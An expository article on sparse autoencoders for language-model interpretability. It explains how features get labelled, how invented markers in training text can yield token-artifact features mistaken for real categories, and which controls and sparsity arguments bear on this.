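# Token artifacts in sparse autoencoder features: telling an invented marker from the structure it marks

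## Sparse autoencoders and invented markers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts that a person can inspect one at a time. These parts are called features (or "latents" in some papers), and each one usually gets a short English description, such as "legal terms" or "text in Arabic script". The description is a guess about what activates the feature, and it is especially easy to get wrong when someone has used an invented marker, such as a bracketed tag or a made-up suffix, to show a distinction in the training text. The marker and the distinction then always appear together, so a feature that detects only the marker (a token artifact, for short) can be mistaken for one that represents the distinction.

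### Tokens, activations and the autoencoder

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or symbols. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) describes a text generator with a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens, about four times the size of comparable ones at the time. It had single tokens for most common words and split rarer ones into sub-word pieces. A single written character can also be split into several tokens. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a small model in which the Arabic letter ث is split into two tokens. The Arabic-script feature it examines typically fired only on the last token of such a letter.

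The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other positions and a feedforward block transforms the result. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. The vector at one position and one layer is called an activation. After a few layers, the activation at "fell" also carries some information from earlier tokens, but none from later tokens, because a mask keeps each position from drawing on later ones.

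Single entries of these vectors, the neurons, make poor units of study. One neuron in the model of Bricken and colleagues responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction that runs across many neurons. If so, an activation $x$ is approximately a sum

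$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant offset. For any one activation, most of the $f_i$ should be zero.

An SAE learns such a decomposition from examples. In the baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out, an encoder computes the feature activations $z$ and a decoder rebuilds the original vector from them:

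$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature writes. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

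The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the feature activations and multiplies the sum by a coefficient $\lambda$, which the researcher has to tune. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that without this penalty, the network could reconstruct its input without separating anything. If the penalty is too high, the network discards information. The TopK variant of Gao and colleagues keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty term.

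The dictionaries can be very large. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into anything from 512 to 131,072 features, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. But the loss has no term for meaning. It rewards accurate and economical reconstruction, and recovering some particular structure is, in the words of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, "a separate endpoint". (Economy can even favour the marker over what it marks, for reasons that need an argument of their own.)

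### How a feature gets its label

The features of a trained sparse autoencoder are numbered but not named. The most direct way to name one is to run a large corpus through the model, rank the passages by how strongly they activate the feature, and read the top ones. Shu and colleagues call this MaxAct and formalize it as selecting, from all text spans, the $K$ whose activations have the largest total dot product with the feature's direction. The researcher then labels the feature with whatever those spans have in common. The rationale is that a sparse feature is nearly always off, so it should activate for one particular pattern.

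There are too many such lists, millions of them, to read by hand. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to interpret them for neurons, and others soon applied the method to SAEs. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a similar open pipeline. They collected activations over 10 million tokens of web text, then showed an explainer model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature, with the activating tokens emphasised and their strengths listed. The explainer wrote a label, and a second model tried to use that label to tell activating passages from others. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

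A feature's label depends a good deal on which passages are used to produce it. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest examples, the labels were concise and specific but often failed to cover the rest of what the feature responded to. When they sampled evenly across the range of strengths, some labels became too broad to be informative. A label that is too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" gets a high score. This happens because the scoring method of Bills and colleagues mostly rewards a label for covering the cases where the feature fires, and penalises it much less for the many other uses of "stop" where the feature does not fire. *SAEExplainer* (2026) finds over-generalisation widespread in automated labelling, though that paper proposes a rival method.

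Features that really do track tokens are common, and they are not a defect. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports features that fired only on apostrophes, only on full stops, or only on "the". It also lists the labels GPT-4 gave to the first five features of one dictionary, with a score for how well each label predicted the feature's activity on other text. The two best scores were 0.57, for a label about the number 5, and 0.55, for a label about the letter W. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored below zero. Five features are too few to generalise from, and they come from layer 1, close to the input, where one would expect token detectors. Still, they are a reminder that a label describing meaning is often less accurate than one describing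 a token.

The usual safeguards are even weaker for an invented marker. Paulo and colleagues introduce five scoring methods, including "fuzzing", which tests whether a label picks out the right tokens, and "detection", which tests whether it picks out the right passages. A label that names tokens but misses the context can do well on fuzzing and comparatively badly on detection, especially if the tokens are common. But an invented tag may occur only in the passages it marks. A scorer could then find the right passages by looking for the tag, and the gap between the two scores, which might have revealed the problem, would presumably close. In a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues class a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence for what a feature means.

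### Where invented markers come from

Some markers exist to steer generation. Keskar and colleagues trained their model, CTRL, on text with a control code, such as "Wikipedia", "Reviews" or "Horror", at the start of every sequence. Further codes could follow, such as a star rating for a review, and web documents began with their address. The model learned the probability of each token given the earlier tokens and the code. Prompted with "A knife", it continued with a stabbing scene under "Horror" and with praise for a kitchen tool under "Reviews". These codes are ordinary words put to an artificial use, so a model whose training text contains "horror" elsewhere can use what it learned from those occurrences. A code like "[R]" would give it much less prior information.

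Linguists and computer scientists also build markers into artificial languages to find out what a model can learn. In the best-known case, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (*Mission*, 2024) altered English text in various ways and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version. Most of their "impossible languages" shuffle or reverse the words, and only the "Hop" languages change verb inflection. In these, every third-person present verb returns to its base form and a special token marks its number and tense, S for singular and P for plural. In NoHop, the English-like control, the token comes straight after the verb, so "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean S his very messy bookshelf". The token comes four tokens later in TokenHop and four words later in WordHop. The models learned to expect the markers in the right places in all three languages, but did best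 in NoHop. A critical reply, *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones* (2024), questions the comparison's relevance to the grammatical rules that linguists care about, but accepts that GPT-2 was worse at WordHop than at NoHop.

In the same experiment, the language PartialReverse has a token R at a random point in each sentence, and everything after R runs backwards. The control language, NoReverse, has R in the same places, but its sentences are otherwise plain English, so R means nothing there. Nobody could tell from the token alone whether it marks a reversal.

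*From Parallels to Divergence* (Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026) uses made-up suffixes to study action nominals, phrases like "John's destruction of the city" that express an event as a noun. The study generated 96 artificial languages from the same English material, attaching suffixes directly to English stems: -ge for possessors, -ob for oblique phrases, and -ca for one of the two participants in a transitive clause. A typical result is "Johnge destroying cityob shocks everyoneca". The same suffix -ca marks the participant that undergoes the action in half of the languages and the one that carries it out in the other half. Because no hyphen or space separates the stem from the suffix, a tokenizer may or may not split the word there.

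Ordinary corpora also contain markers, often unplanned ones. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, counted structural markup in thirteen public corpora and found it in 74.0% of the documents in a slice of Dolma 3 that a vision-language model had converted from PDFs. Books3, once a major source of books for training, was processed by a script that ran an HTML-to-Markdown converter on its default settings, which put "#" signs in front of novels' chapter titles. The developers of Llama 3, by contrast, stripped Markdown out because they found that it harmed performance. Although Markdown is a public convention, it can cause the same problem as a marker invented by an experimenter. In narrative text, by Freeburg's estimate, about 97% of such marks stand at a real boundary, so a feature for "a new chapter begins" and a feature for the sign itself would fire in nearly the same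 places.

### A running example

One small example makes the later tests easier to follow. It is an illustration, and nobody has trained a model on it. The category is whether the writer witnessed an event or is reporting it from someone else. Three notations express the same category:

| Notation | Reported | Witnessed | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: final tag | The bridge fell [R] | The bridge fell [W] | SAE training and feature selection |
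| B: verb suffix | The bridge fell-tu | The bridge fell-ka | SAE training and feature selection |
| C: initial symbol | ◆ The bridge fell | ◇ The bridge fell | testing only |

The category is real. Linguists call it evidentiality, and some languages require speakers to mark it in the grammar. Turkish, for instance, has one past-tense ending for events the speaker vouches for directly and another, -miş, for events known from hearsay or inference. English speakers can make the same distinction with phrases such as "I saw" and "apparently", but they do not have to.

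The words "The bridge fell" are the same whether or not the writer was there, so the marker is the only evidence of the category within the sentence. Because the model can't use later tokens, the marker's position determines where the category can affect the activations. With notation A, activations before the tag can't register the category, except as a guess from earlier sentences. With notation C, the symbol comes before every word of the sentence, so any of those words might carry the information. A single feature for "reported" could therefore fire at quite different points in the two notations. Notation C must appear in the language model's training data or prompt for its symbols to mean anything to the model, but it must not appear in the SAE's training data.

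### Two learners

An SAE study of such a corpus involves two separate processes of learning, and either can stop at the marker.

The language model is trained first, to predict the next token. From notation A it might learn only that "[R]" or "[W]" often follows a finished statement. It can learn more only if the tags correlate with the rest of the text, for instance if "according to the police" tends to come before "[R]" and "I ran for cover" before "[W]". If someone had attached the tags at random, there would be no category to learn, just as there is nothing to learn from the R in NoReverse except that it occurs.

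There is some evidence that models connect a marker to what it marks, beyond learning its form. Kallini and colleagues took internal activations from a sentence with a plural subject, inserted them into the same sentence with a singular subject, and checked whether the model now preferred the plural marker P to the singular marker S. In NoHop it did so almost every time after about 1,500 training steps, so the model had connected the marker to the subject's number. But number is visible in the words before the marker, which makes it easier to learn than the distinction between witnessed and reported. The experiment also tests how a model predicts a marker, not what it does after reading one. The models of Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld learned more unevenly across constructions. Given pairs of sentences that differed only in correctness, they preferred the right marking of the affected participant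 97.9% of the time in ordinary transitive clauses, but the right marking of the agent inside action nominals less than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

An SAE is trained only on the language model's activations, so it can't supply a category the model hasn't learned, however large its dictionary. Even if the model has learned the category, the SAE may not give it a feature of its own. Bricken and colleagues worried that, because their SAE was trained on activations, its features could in principle reflect structure in the text without affecting what the model does. They tested this with a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of their training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. When they removed the feature's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, but it can't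 distinguish a marker from the category it marks, because a script is defined by its characters.

A feature that fires only on "[R]" may reflect a fault in the dictionary, or it may accurately reflect a language model that learned only the tag, not the distinction it marks. Telling these apart requires looking at the activations without the SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing classifiers built on SAE features with classifiers trained directly on the original activations. In the running example, the comparison would have to use text without tags. If a direct classifier can distinguish reported from witnessed events in that text and no single SAE feature can, the information was in the model and the SAE lost it or spread it over many features.

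## What counts as a token artifact

A feature is a token artifact if someone says it represents a category when the marker's tokens are enough to explain its activity. A feature that fires on "[R]" and is labeled "the tag [R]" is not an artifact, however narrow it is. The same feature is an artifact if it is labeled "reported events", because that label implies it should also fire on reported events in text without tags.

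"Enough to explain" can have a fairly exact meaning. Let $f$ be the feature's activation, $m$ the marker tokens in the sentence (possibly none) and $c$ the category. If the marker explains the feature, the category adds nothing once one knows the marker:

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid m, c] = \mathbb{E}[f \mid m]$$

If the feature follows the category, the marker adds nothing once one knows the category:

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid m, c] = \mathbb{E}[f \mid c]$$

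In a corpus with a single notation, markers and category values correspond one to one. Both equations then hold for every feature, and more text of the same kind can't help us choose between them. Adding a second notation can make the second equation fail. "Reported" now appears as both "[R]" and "-tu", and the equation fails for a feature that fires on only one of them. The first equation still can't fail, because no marker occurs with two values of the category. Testing it requires text where the category changes but the marker stays the same, which means either sentences with no marker or sentences that contain the marker's tokens without their meaning.

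Real features will rarely satisfy either equation exactly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a graded measure, the share of a feature's total activation that falls on its 30 strongest tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked features had more than half of their activation on those tokens. A high share is a reason to test a feature further, but it doesn't show that the feature is an artifact. In tagged text, the tag may be the only place the category is visible, so a genuine category feature would also have its activation concentrated there.

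### Four readings of one feature

Suppose that a feature is active at the end of "The bridge fell [R]" and nowhere else in the sentence. It could be a detector of that exact token, or of bracketed tags in general, "[W]" and "[sic]" included. It could respond to the marker's value, firing on "[R]" and "-tu" because both stood for "reported" in the training text, but on no other sign of the category. Or it could be a category feature, which follows reported events however the writer expresses them. (If the tokenizer splits "[R]" into several pieces, "exact token" means that sequence, and the feature would most likely fire on the last piece.)

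The four readings predict different results on other sentences. "Fires" here means that the feature is clearly active somewhere in the sentence.

| Reading | Tag [R] | Tag [W] | Suffix -tu | Held-out symbol ◆ | Paraphrase: "Apparently the bridge fell" | Marker tokens without the category: "Press [R] to restart" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-token detector | fires | silent | silent | silent | silent | fires |
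| Bracketed-tag detector | fires | fires | silent | silent | silent | fires |
| Marker-value reader | fires | silent | fires | silent | silent | probably fires |
| Category feature | fires | silent | fires | fires | fires | silent |

Top-activating passages from text in notation A mostly fall under the first column, where all four readings make the same prediction. Adding "[W]" rules out only the bracketed-tag detector. The prediction for "◆" holds only if the language model has learned the symbol. The marker-value reader is listed as "probably" firing on the keyboard instruction because it might also depend on the tag's usual place at the end of a statement.

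Some features will match no row. A feature that fires on "◆" but not on "apparently" would suggest that the model treats the three notations as a single code but doesn't connect that code with English. Such a feature isn't fully a category feature, but it isn't tied to the tokens of the training notations either.

The last four columns amount to four controls: a second notation, a held-out notation, a paraphrase control and a lexical control. They follow the ordinary experimental logic of changing one thing and holding the rest fixed, but they are not an established protocol. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) comes close to combining two of them. For each passage that contains a certain reasoning relation, a language model writes a new passage that keeps the relation but drops every listed cue word and its variants. A set of negative passages does the reverse, using words on which features had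 fired in ordinary content. The features and their activation cutoffs stay frozen throughout. The cues are English words and there is no second notation, so the design covers only part of what a test of an invented marker would need.

These tests can also support the broader reading. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models propose labels for a feature, write sentences to test them and revise them based on the measured activations. One feature of Gemma-2-2b fired on thread-locking code in Python, C++ and Java, which each write it differently, and stayed at baseline for "He turned the lock on the door." This is roughly what the table predicts for a category feature, with programming languages in place of notations.

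### Where the error enters

The mistake can come from the language model, the SAE, the choice of feature or the label, and each source needs a different fix.

The language model may have learned only where "[R]" tends to occur, or it may never have seen the tags, if only the SAE's training text contains them. The online essay *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* describes a hypothetical language model trained on a corpus without Wikipedia, and an SAE trained on that model's activations over text that includes Wikipedia. The essay predicts that the SAE would find features for Wikipedia's citation syntax, even though the model had no reason to learn a direction for it. This is a conjecture, but it is plausible for invented tags, because a tag's tokens affect the activations whether or not the model has learned anything about them. A tag detector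 that arose this way would reflect the SAE's corpus more than the model, so a study needs to record which notations each network's training text contained.

The SAE can also fail to capture a category that the model represents. In a test with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs explained 71% of the variance in their input but recovered only 9% of the features, which were the most frequent ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains any particular feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues list four possible reasons why a search for a grammatical distinction might fail: the choice of activations, the constraints on the dictionary, its training data and the encoding procedure. They also warn that a dictionary can split a concept over several features or represent part of it with a more specialised one, so a feature's failure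 to activate doesn't prove that the information is missing.

Even when the dictionary holds both a tag detector and a category feature, the researcher may pick the wrong one. A common method is to rank features by how much more active they are in one set of texts than in another. If the "reported" texts all contain "[R]" and the "witnessed" texts never do, a tag detector separates them perfectly and will rank at or near the top. This problem already occurs with ordinary English. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* selected candidate "reasoning" features by contrast, then inserted a few of their associated tokens into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the candidates became active, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Selection by contrast would probably do worse with invented tags, because a tag can match its category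 without exception, while English cue words are only loosely tied to reasoning.

The last possibility is that the researcher has a good token feature but labels it too broadly. Han and colleagues compared their labels with those on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features. Neuronpedia labeled one feature of Qwen3-4b "English negative contractions", but the feature fired only on "can't" and did not respond to "won't" or "don't". Another feature, labeled as relating to land-based habitats, animals and planets, responded to the word "terrestrial" and fragments of it. A third, labeled as relating to Java exceptions, tracked the string "IllegalArgument". These examples showcase a rival labeling method, but the study's broader test gave similar results, though it covered only ten features per layer. A language model wrote new sentences from each label, and the score was the share of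 sentences that activated the feature above half of its highest known activation. At layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, Neuronpedia's labels scored 0.12 and the revised ones 0.67.

Labels drift like this partly because of what the labeller sees. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *SAEVerbalizer* that an explanation drawn from top examples describes what the examples have in common, which need not be what the feature represents. Tagged passages share both the tag and the category. Comparing them with random inactive passages doesn't help much. As Paulo and colleagues point out, a given token is unlikely to appear in such passages, so they can't show whether a feature responds to the token everywhere or only in some contexts. Meng and colleagues propose training a model to describe a feature from its direction alone. But the model is trained on Neuronpedia labels, which come from top examples,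 and scored on its agreement with labels of that kind, so it could well learn their mistakes.

### The objection that the feature is real

A feature for "[R]" may be a true feature of the model with only its label wrong. There is good evidence that token features generally affect the model's output. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that fire on one vocabulary item and its variants, drawn from 3.9 million features in six language models. They subtracted each feature's contribution wherever it was active and measured how much less the model then favoured the feature's own token as the next one. In 178 of 208 layer conditions, the drop was significantly larger than for comparable features of other kinds. However, the test concerns predicting a token, not what the model does after reading one.

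How much a token feature matters seems to depend on the SAE. In the LlamaScope family of SAEs, 96% to 98% of the tokens kept nearly the same rank after the removal, perhaps because other features carried the same information. For most of the GemmaScope SAEs, the figure was 62% to 71%. The cause of this gap is unclear, since the two families belong to different language models and differ in training data and method. Still, calling something a true feature of the model is a stronger claim than calling it a feature in a particular SAE's dictionary.

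Most of the objection is consistent with the definition, which locates the artifact in a claim about the feature. If only the label is wrong, a better label fixes the problem. Cho and colleagues found that for GPT-2 Small, 64% of the labels of single-token features contained the token itself. The other 36% may describe the token in different words, but some probably need relabelling. Relabelling doesn't help when the error occurred earlier. If the researcher chose a tag detector and overlooked a category feature, renaming the detector doesn't answer the original question of whether the model represents reported events. The same is true if the SAE lost the category.

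### Endings that belong to the grammar

English "-ed" and "-s" also mark categories, and it would be odd to call every feature that fires on them an artifact. English is irregular enough to provide controls. "Went" and "fell" are past tense without "-ed", while "wicked" has the ending without the tense. The "-s" in "cats" marks a plural noun, but in "runs" it marks a singular verb. A feature for past tense should fire on "went" and not on "wicked". If it does the opposite, it is detecting letters instead. A regular invented notation has no such exceptions, so the experimenter has to write them.

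Languages write the same grammatical categories with different endings, so a single token is unlikely to explain a feature that many languages share. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* trained SAEs on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B and found such shared features for number, gender and tense. Removing only these features brought a classifier close to chance across languages. However, the models had seen a lot of text in natural languages, and an invented notation would make up a far smaller share of the training data.

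Other features respond to endings in general. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists one whose label describes Bulgarian endings for tense, number, gender, case or aspect. If the label is right, this feature is the counterpart of the bracketed-tag detector, because it fires on a grammatical marker regardless of what it marks.

Methods for natural language don't always carry over to invented markers. To check whether a classifier had merely memorised words, *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) gave every word type a random part of speech and retrained the classifier. A classifier that relied on word identity would fit the random labels as well as the real ones. This comparison is useful with thousands of words but uninformative with only "[R]" and "[W]", because a random assignment either gives both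 tags the same label, keeps their original labels, or swaps them.

Obligatory markers are harder to test because a language that requires a marker on every reported statement may have no unmarked text for a paraphrase control, and the marker is part of what linguists mean by the grammatical category. Turkish -miş still allows a lexical control, because it also forms participles that don't mark hearsay, as in *pişmiş yemek* ("cooked food"). A feature that fires on the evidential ending but not on the participle plausibly represents the grammatical category. Showing that it represents hearsay as a meaning would also require testing whether it responds to a Turkish phrase for "according to the neighbours". Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly expect a grammatical feature to follow its contrast through suitable lexical controls, but they don't require a lexical feature to survive a change of word.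 The appropriate test therefore depends on the claim, so a claim about an invented marker needs to specify whether it concerns the notation's grammar or the meaning behind it.

Finally, a feature may fire only on the marker and still encode the category, because the model could combine information from the preceding words at "[R]". Such a feature would not fire in untagged text, so it would look like an exact-token detector in the table. Its activation strength could distinguish it, for instance if it fired more strongly on "[R]" after "according to the police" than after "I ran for cover". In the first equation, $f$ would vary with $c$ while $m$ stayed the same. *symbol concept dissociation in sae steering* notes that a feature can correlate almost perfectly with a tag and have little effect downstream, so steering offers a separate check.

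### When the labelling supplies the marker

The labelling procedure can also make the reverse error by adding a marker to text that contains none. Explainer prompts often put delimiters around the active tokens to highlight them. Paulo and colleagues' prompt uses double angle brackets and includes an instruction not to mention them. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies a relative of the SAE, gives the same instruction for its « » marks.

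Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, left that instruction out. They collected the 16 strongest contexts for each of the 36,864 features in an SAE trained on the small language model SmolLM2. They then asked GPT5-mini for a short description that took into account the tokens in double angle brackets. Their appendix lists 21 features under the heading "Markers", and 16 of the labels describe double angle brackets. One label describes tokens "enclosed in double-angle brackets", whatever their class or meaning. The paper presents such placeholder markers among the concepts its tool discovered.

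The brackets almost certainly came from the prompt. One label describes web addresses with the full stop inside double angle brackets, supposedly to disguise the address. Another includes Avogadro's number, 6.022 × 10²³, with brackets around the "22". People don't write numbers that way, but a highlighter that marks one active token at a time would produce this. The appendix gives the labels without the original passages, so a few could describe real brackets, which occur in program code. The paper doesn't discuss whether the highlighting caused the labels.

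If the brackets were added to the passages for display, the features never responded to them. Their actual trigger is unknown. GPT5-mini may have described the brackets when the highlighted words had nothing else obvious in common. The mistake also affects where features appear in the tool, Concept Explorer, which places features with similar descriptions near each other. Unrelated features with the same wrong description would form a cluster and look like related concepts.

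This is easy to check by searching the original passages for the brackets. One can also avoid delimiters and give the explainer a list of words with their activation values. *FADE* (2025), a framework for scoring feature descriptions, compared the two formats and found that the list with values did slightly better on average. For SAE features of Gemma-2-2b, purity, a measure of whether strong activations are exclusive to the described concept, was 0.69 with delimiters and 0.72 with the list.

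The numeric format has a further advantage for a corpus with invented tags, because telling the explainer to ignore the delimiters works only if the text has no similar marks of its own. If the notation under study also uses brackets, an explainer that applies the instruction too broadly might leave the real tag out of the label and describe the category instead, which would produce a token artifact.

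## Why a sparse dictionary can settle on the marker

An SAE can learn a feature for the tag and none for the category even when the language model represents both. The current token accounts for much of each activation, and the sparsity penalty favours whatever the SAE can reconstruct with few features.

### How much of an activation comes from the current token

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, tested how much of a token's original vector remains after a model's layers have added to it. They ran about 38,000 prompts through several language models and compared the activation at the end of each prompt with the activation the same model produces when it reads the last token alone. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was high in every model and at every layer. In more than 20% of prompts, the closest match in the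 whole vocabulary was the last token itself or a variant that differed only in capitals or spaces, even in Gemma 2B, which has about 256,000 tokens.

An online post on the same work, also titled *Tokenized SAEs*, adds that the last few tokens approximate an activation well by squared error, but the model predicts text less well from the approximation. The wider context's contribution is therefore small in size but matters for the model's predictions. An SAE's reconstruction loss measures only size, so the SAE lowers it most by reconstructing the part that depends on nearby tokens.

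Dooms and Wilhelm then looked for signs of this in a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. When they fed the model single tokens, 76% of the features activated on at least one. These features may still fire on several tokens or depend on context. They also used the responses to single tokens to predict which tokens would activate each feature in longer text. The top prediction was right for 39% of these features, and at least one prediction was right for 66% of them, or about half of all features in the layer. Some of the other features responded to none of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and their behaviour looked more semantic.

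The remedy that Dooms and Wilhelm propose is a lookup table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The SAE adds the current token's vector to its reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{lookup}}(t)$$

Here $t$ is the current token. The encoder stays the same, but the features no longer have to rebuild the token. With the table, SAEs for GPT-2 small reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features, and fewer than 5% of their features responded strongly to any token on its own. In a blind rating of a small sample, the average complexity of TopK features rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

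A reader of the post objected that the table adds some 50,000 vectors to a dictionary of about 12,000, so an ordinary SAE of the same total size would be a fairer comparison. According to the reply, a small SAE with the table still beat an ordinary one with about 49,000 features. However, the larger SAE was improving slightly faster when training stopped, so the comparison isn't settled.

For an invented marker, the table could remove too much or too little. If "[R]" is a single token, its vector would hold whatever the activations at "[R]" have in common. If the model represents "reported" at every "[R]", the vector would include that category, and the SAE would have no reason to learn a feature for it at that position. If the tokenizer splits the tag, its last piece may be a closing bracket, and the table has only one vector for all closing brackets. Dooms and Wilhelm suggest extending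 the table to sequences of tokens, which would help with split tags but not with the first problem.

### What the sparsity penalty keeps

A token's share of the activation isn't the only reason an SAE might favour a marker. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives a mathematical argument that sparsity itself favours a stable cue over varied content. It models the activation of a passage of reasoning as

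$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a cue that recurs across such passages, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between them, such as phrasing and the division into steps. It is random and spreads evenly over $k-1$ further directions, all perpendicular to $v_1$ and to one another. Its average squared length is 1 however many directions there are, so the varied part has an average energy (squared length) of $b^2$. The analysis also assumes a perfect dictionary with one feature for each direction. This dictionary can represent the varied part, so if that part goes missing, the penalty must be responsible.

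Since the directions are perpendicular, the best activation for each feature doesn't depend on the others. For a direction of strength $a$ and a feature activation $f$, the loss is

$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

With the feature off, the loss is $a^2$. The best positive value is $f = a - \lambda/2$, provided that $a$ is larger than $\lambda/2$, and it lowers the loss by $(a-\lambda/2)^2$. If $a = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$, the feature takes the value 3.5 and saves 12.25 of the original 16. If the same energy of 16 is spread evenly over several directions, the saving shrinks:

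| Number of directions | Strength of each | Saving from each | Total saving out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12.25 | 12.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At 64 directions, each strength equals $\lambda/2$, and turning on a feature adds at least as much sparsity penalty as it removes reconstruction error. The best code therefore leaves all 64 features off, even though together they carry as much energy as the single direction in the first row.

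In the random version, some directions exceed the threshold by chance, so a little of the varied part survives. The paper's theorem limits how much. The expected energy of the features for $g$ is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

With $b = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$, this bound is 48% of $b^2$ for 64 directions, 5.4% for 256 and less than 0.01% for 1,024. The paper proves a similar limit for TopK SAEs. With 1,024 directions and at most ten active features, at most about 17% of the varied energy remains on average.

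The paper presents this theory as motivation for its experiments, in which inserting a few tokens activated many supposed reasoning features. The theory does not model how SAEs train. A real SAE has to learn its dictionary, and it can learn a direction for any combination that recurs. If a concept always used the same mixture of 64 directions, that mixture would be a single direction, and the SAE could represent it with a small sparsity penalty. The penalty becomes large only when the content varies from one passage to the next.

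More importantly for invented markers, sparsity favours compact signals whether or not they are tokens. If the language model represents "reported" with one direction of strength 4, a feature for it saves the same 12.25 as a feature for the tag. Reasoning is a broad behaviour that plausibly takes many forms inside a model, but the difference between witnessed and reported events has only two values. A model that has learned it might well store it compactly, as models appear to do with grammatical number and tense. The theory predicts a token artifact only if the model spreads the category over many directions, and nobody can tell from the training text whether it does.

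In some conditions, sparsity even favours the more general signal. *HiPACE* (2026) analyses a general concept, such as "fruit", and the specific concepts under it, such as "apple" and "pear". An SAE can either use one shared direction for the family or keep the details of each member. In the paper's model, the option with the lower loss changes when the sparsity penalty reaches $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$, where $k$ is now the number of specific concepts active at once and $\alpha$ is the size of the detail each one adds. The formula needs at least two specific concepts active at once, so it doesn't transfer directly to "[R]" and "-tu", which never mark the same sentence.

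### Counting single-token features

If SAEs do tend to settle on tokens, their dictionaries should contain many features for single tokens. Cho and colleagues, whose ablation results came up earlier, also counted such features. They looked at each feature's 20 strongest activations and counted the feature if the second-strongest was at least 30% below the strongest, at least 60% of the 20 fell on forms of the same word, and that word was complete.

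In GPT-2 Small, 364 of 294,912 features met all three criteria, or about 0.12%. (The paper reports 1.48% because it divides the total by the number of features in a single layer.) Of the 364, 91% were in layer 0, before the model has added much context to the activation. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an earlier version of the census with 3.5 million features from five models, describes this concentration in layer 0 as a general finding. The later version, with 3.9 million features from six models, restricts it to GPT-2 Small. In Gemma-2-2B, for which the layer counts come from a different detection method, no layer has more than 6% of the single-token features. A feature from a middle layer may therefore still be a single-token feature.

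The 0.12% share doesn't contradict the 76% that Dooms and Wilhelm found, because the two studies count different things. A feature that responds to a lone "told" and also to many other words counts toward the 76% but not toward the census. The census also requires a complete word, so it would miss most features for invented markers, since "-tu" is a fragment and the last piece of "[R]" may be one too. When Cho and colleagues dropped the complete-word criterion, the count for GPT-2 Small rose from 364 to 4,227. That is still a small minority of the dictionary, so the census doesn't support the idea that SAEs consist mainly of token detectors.

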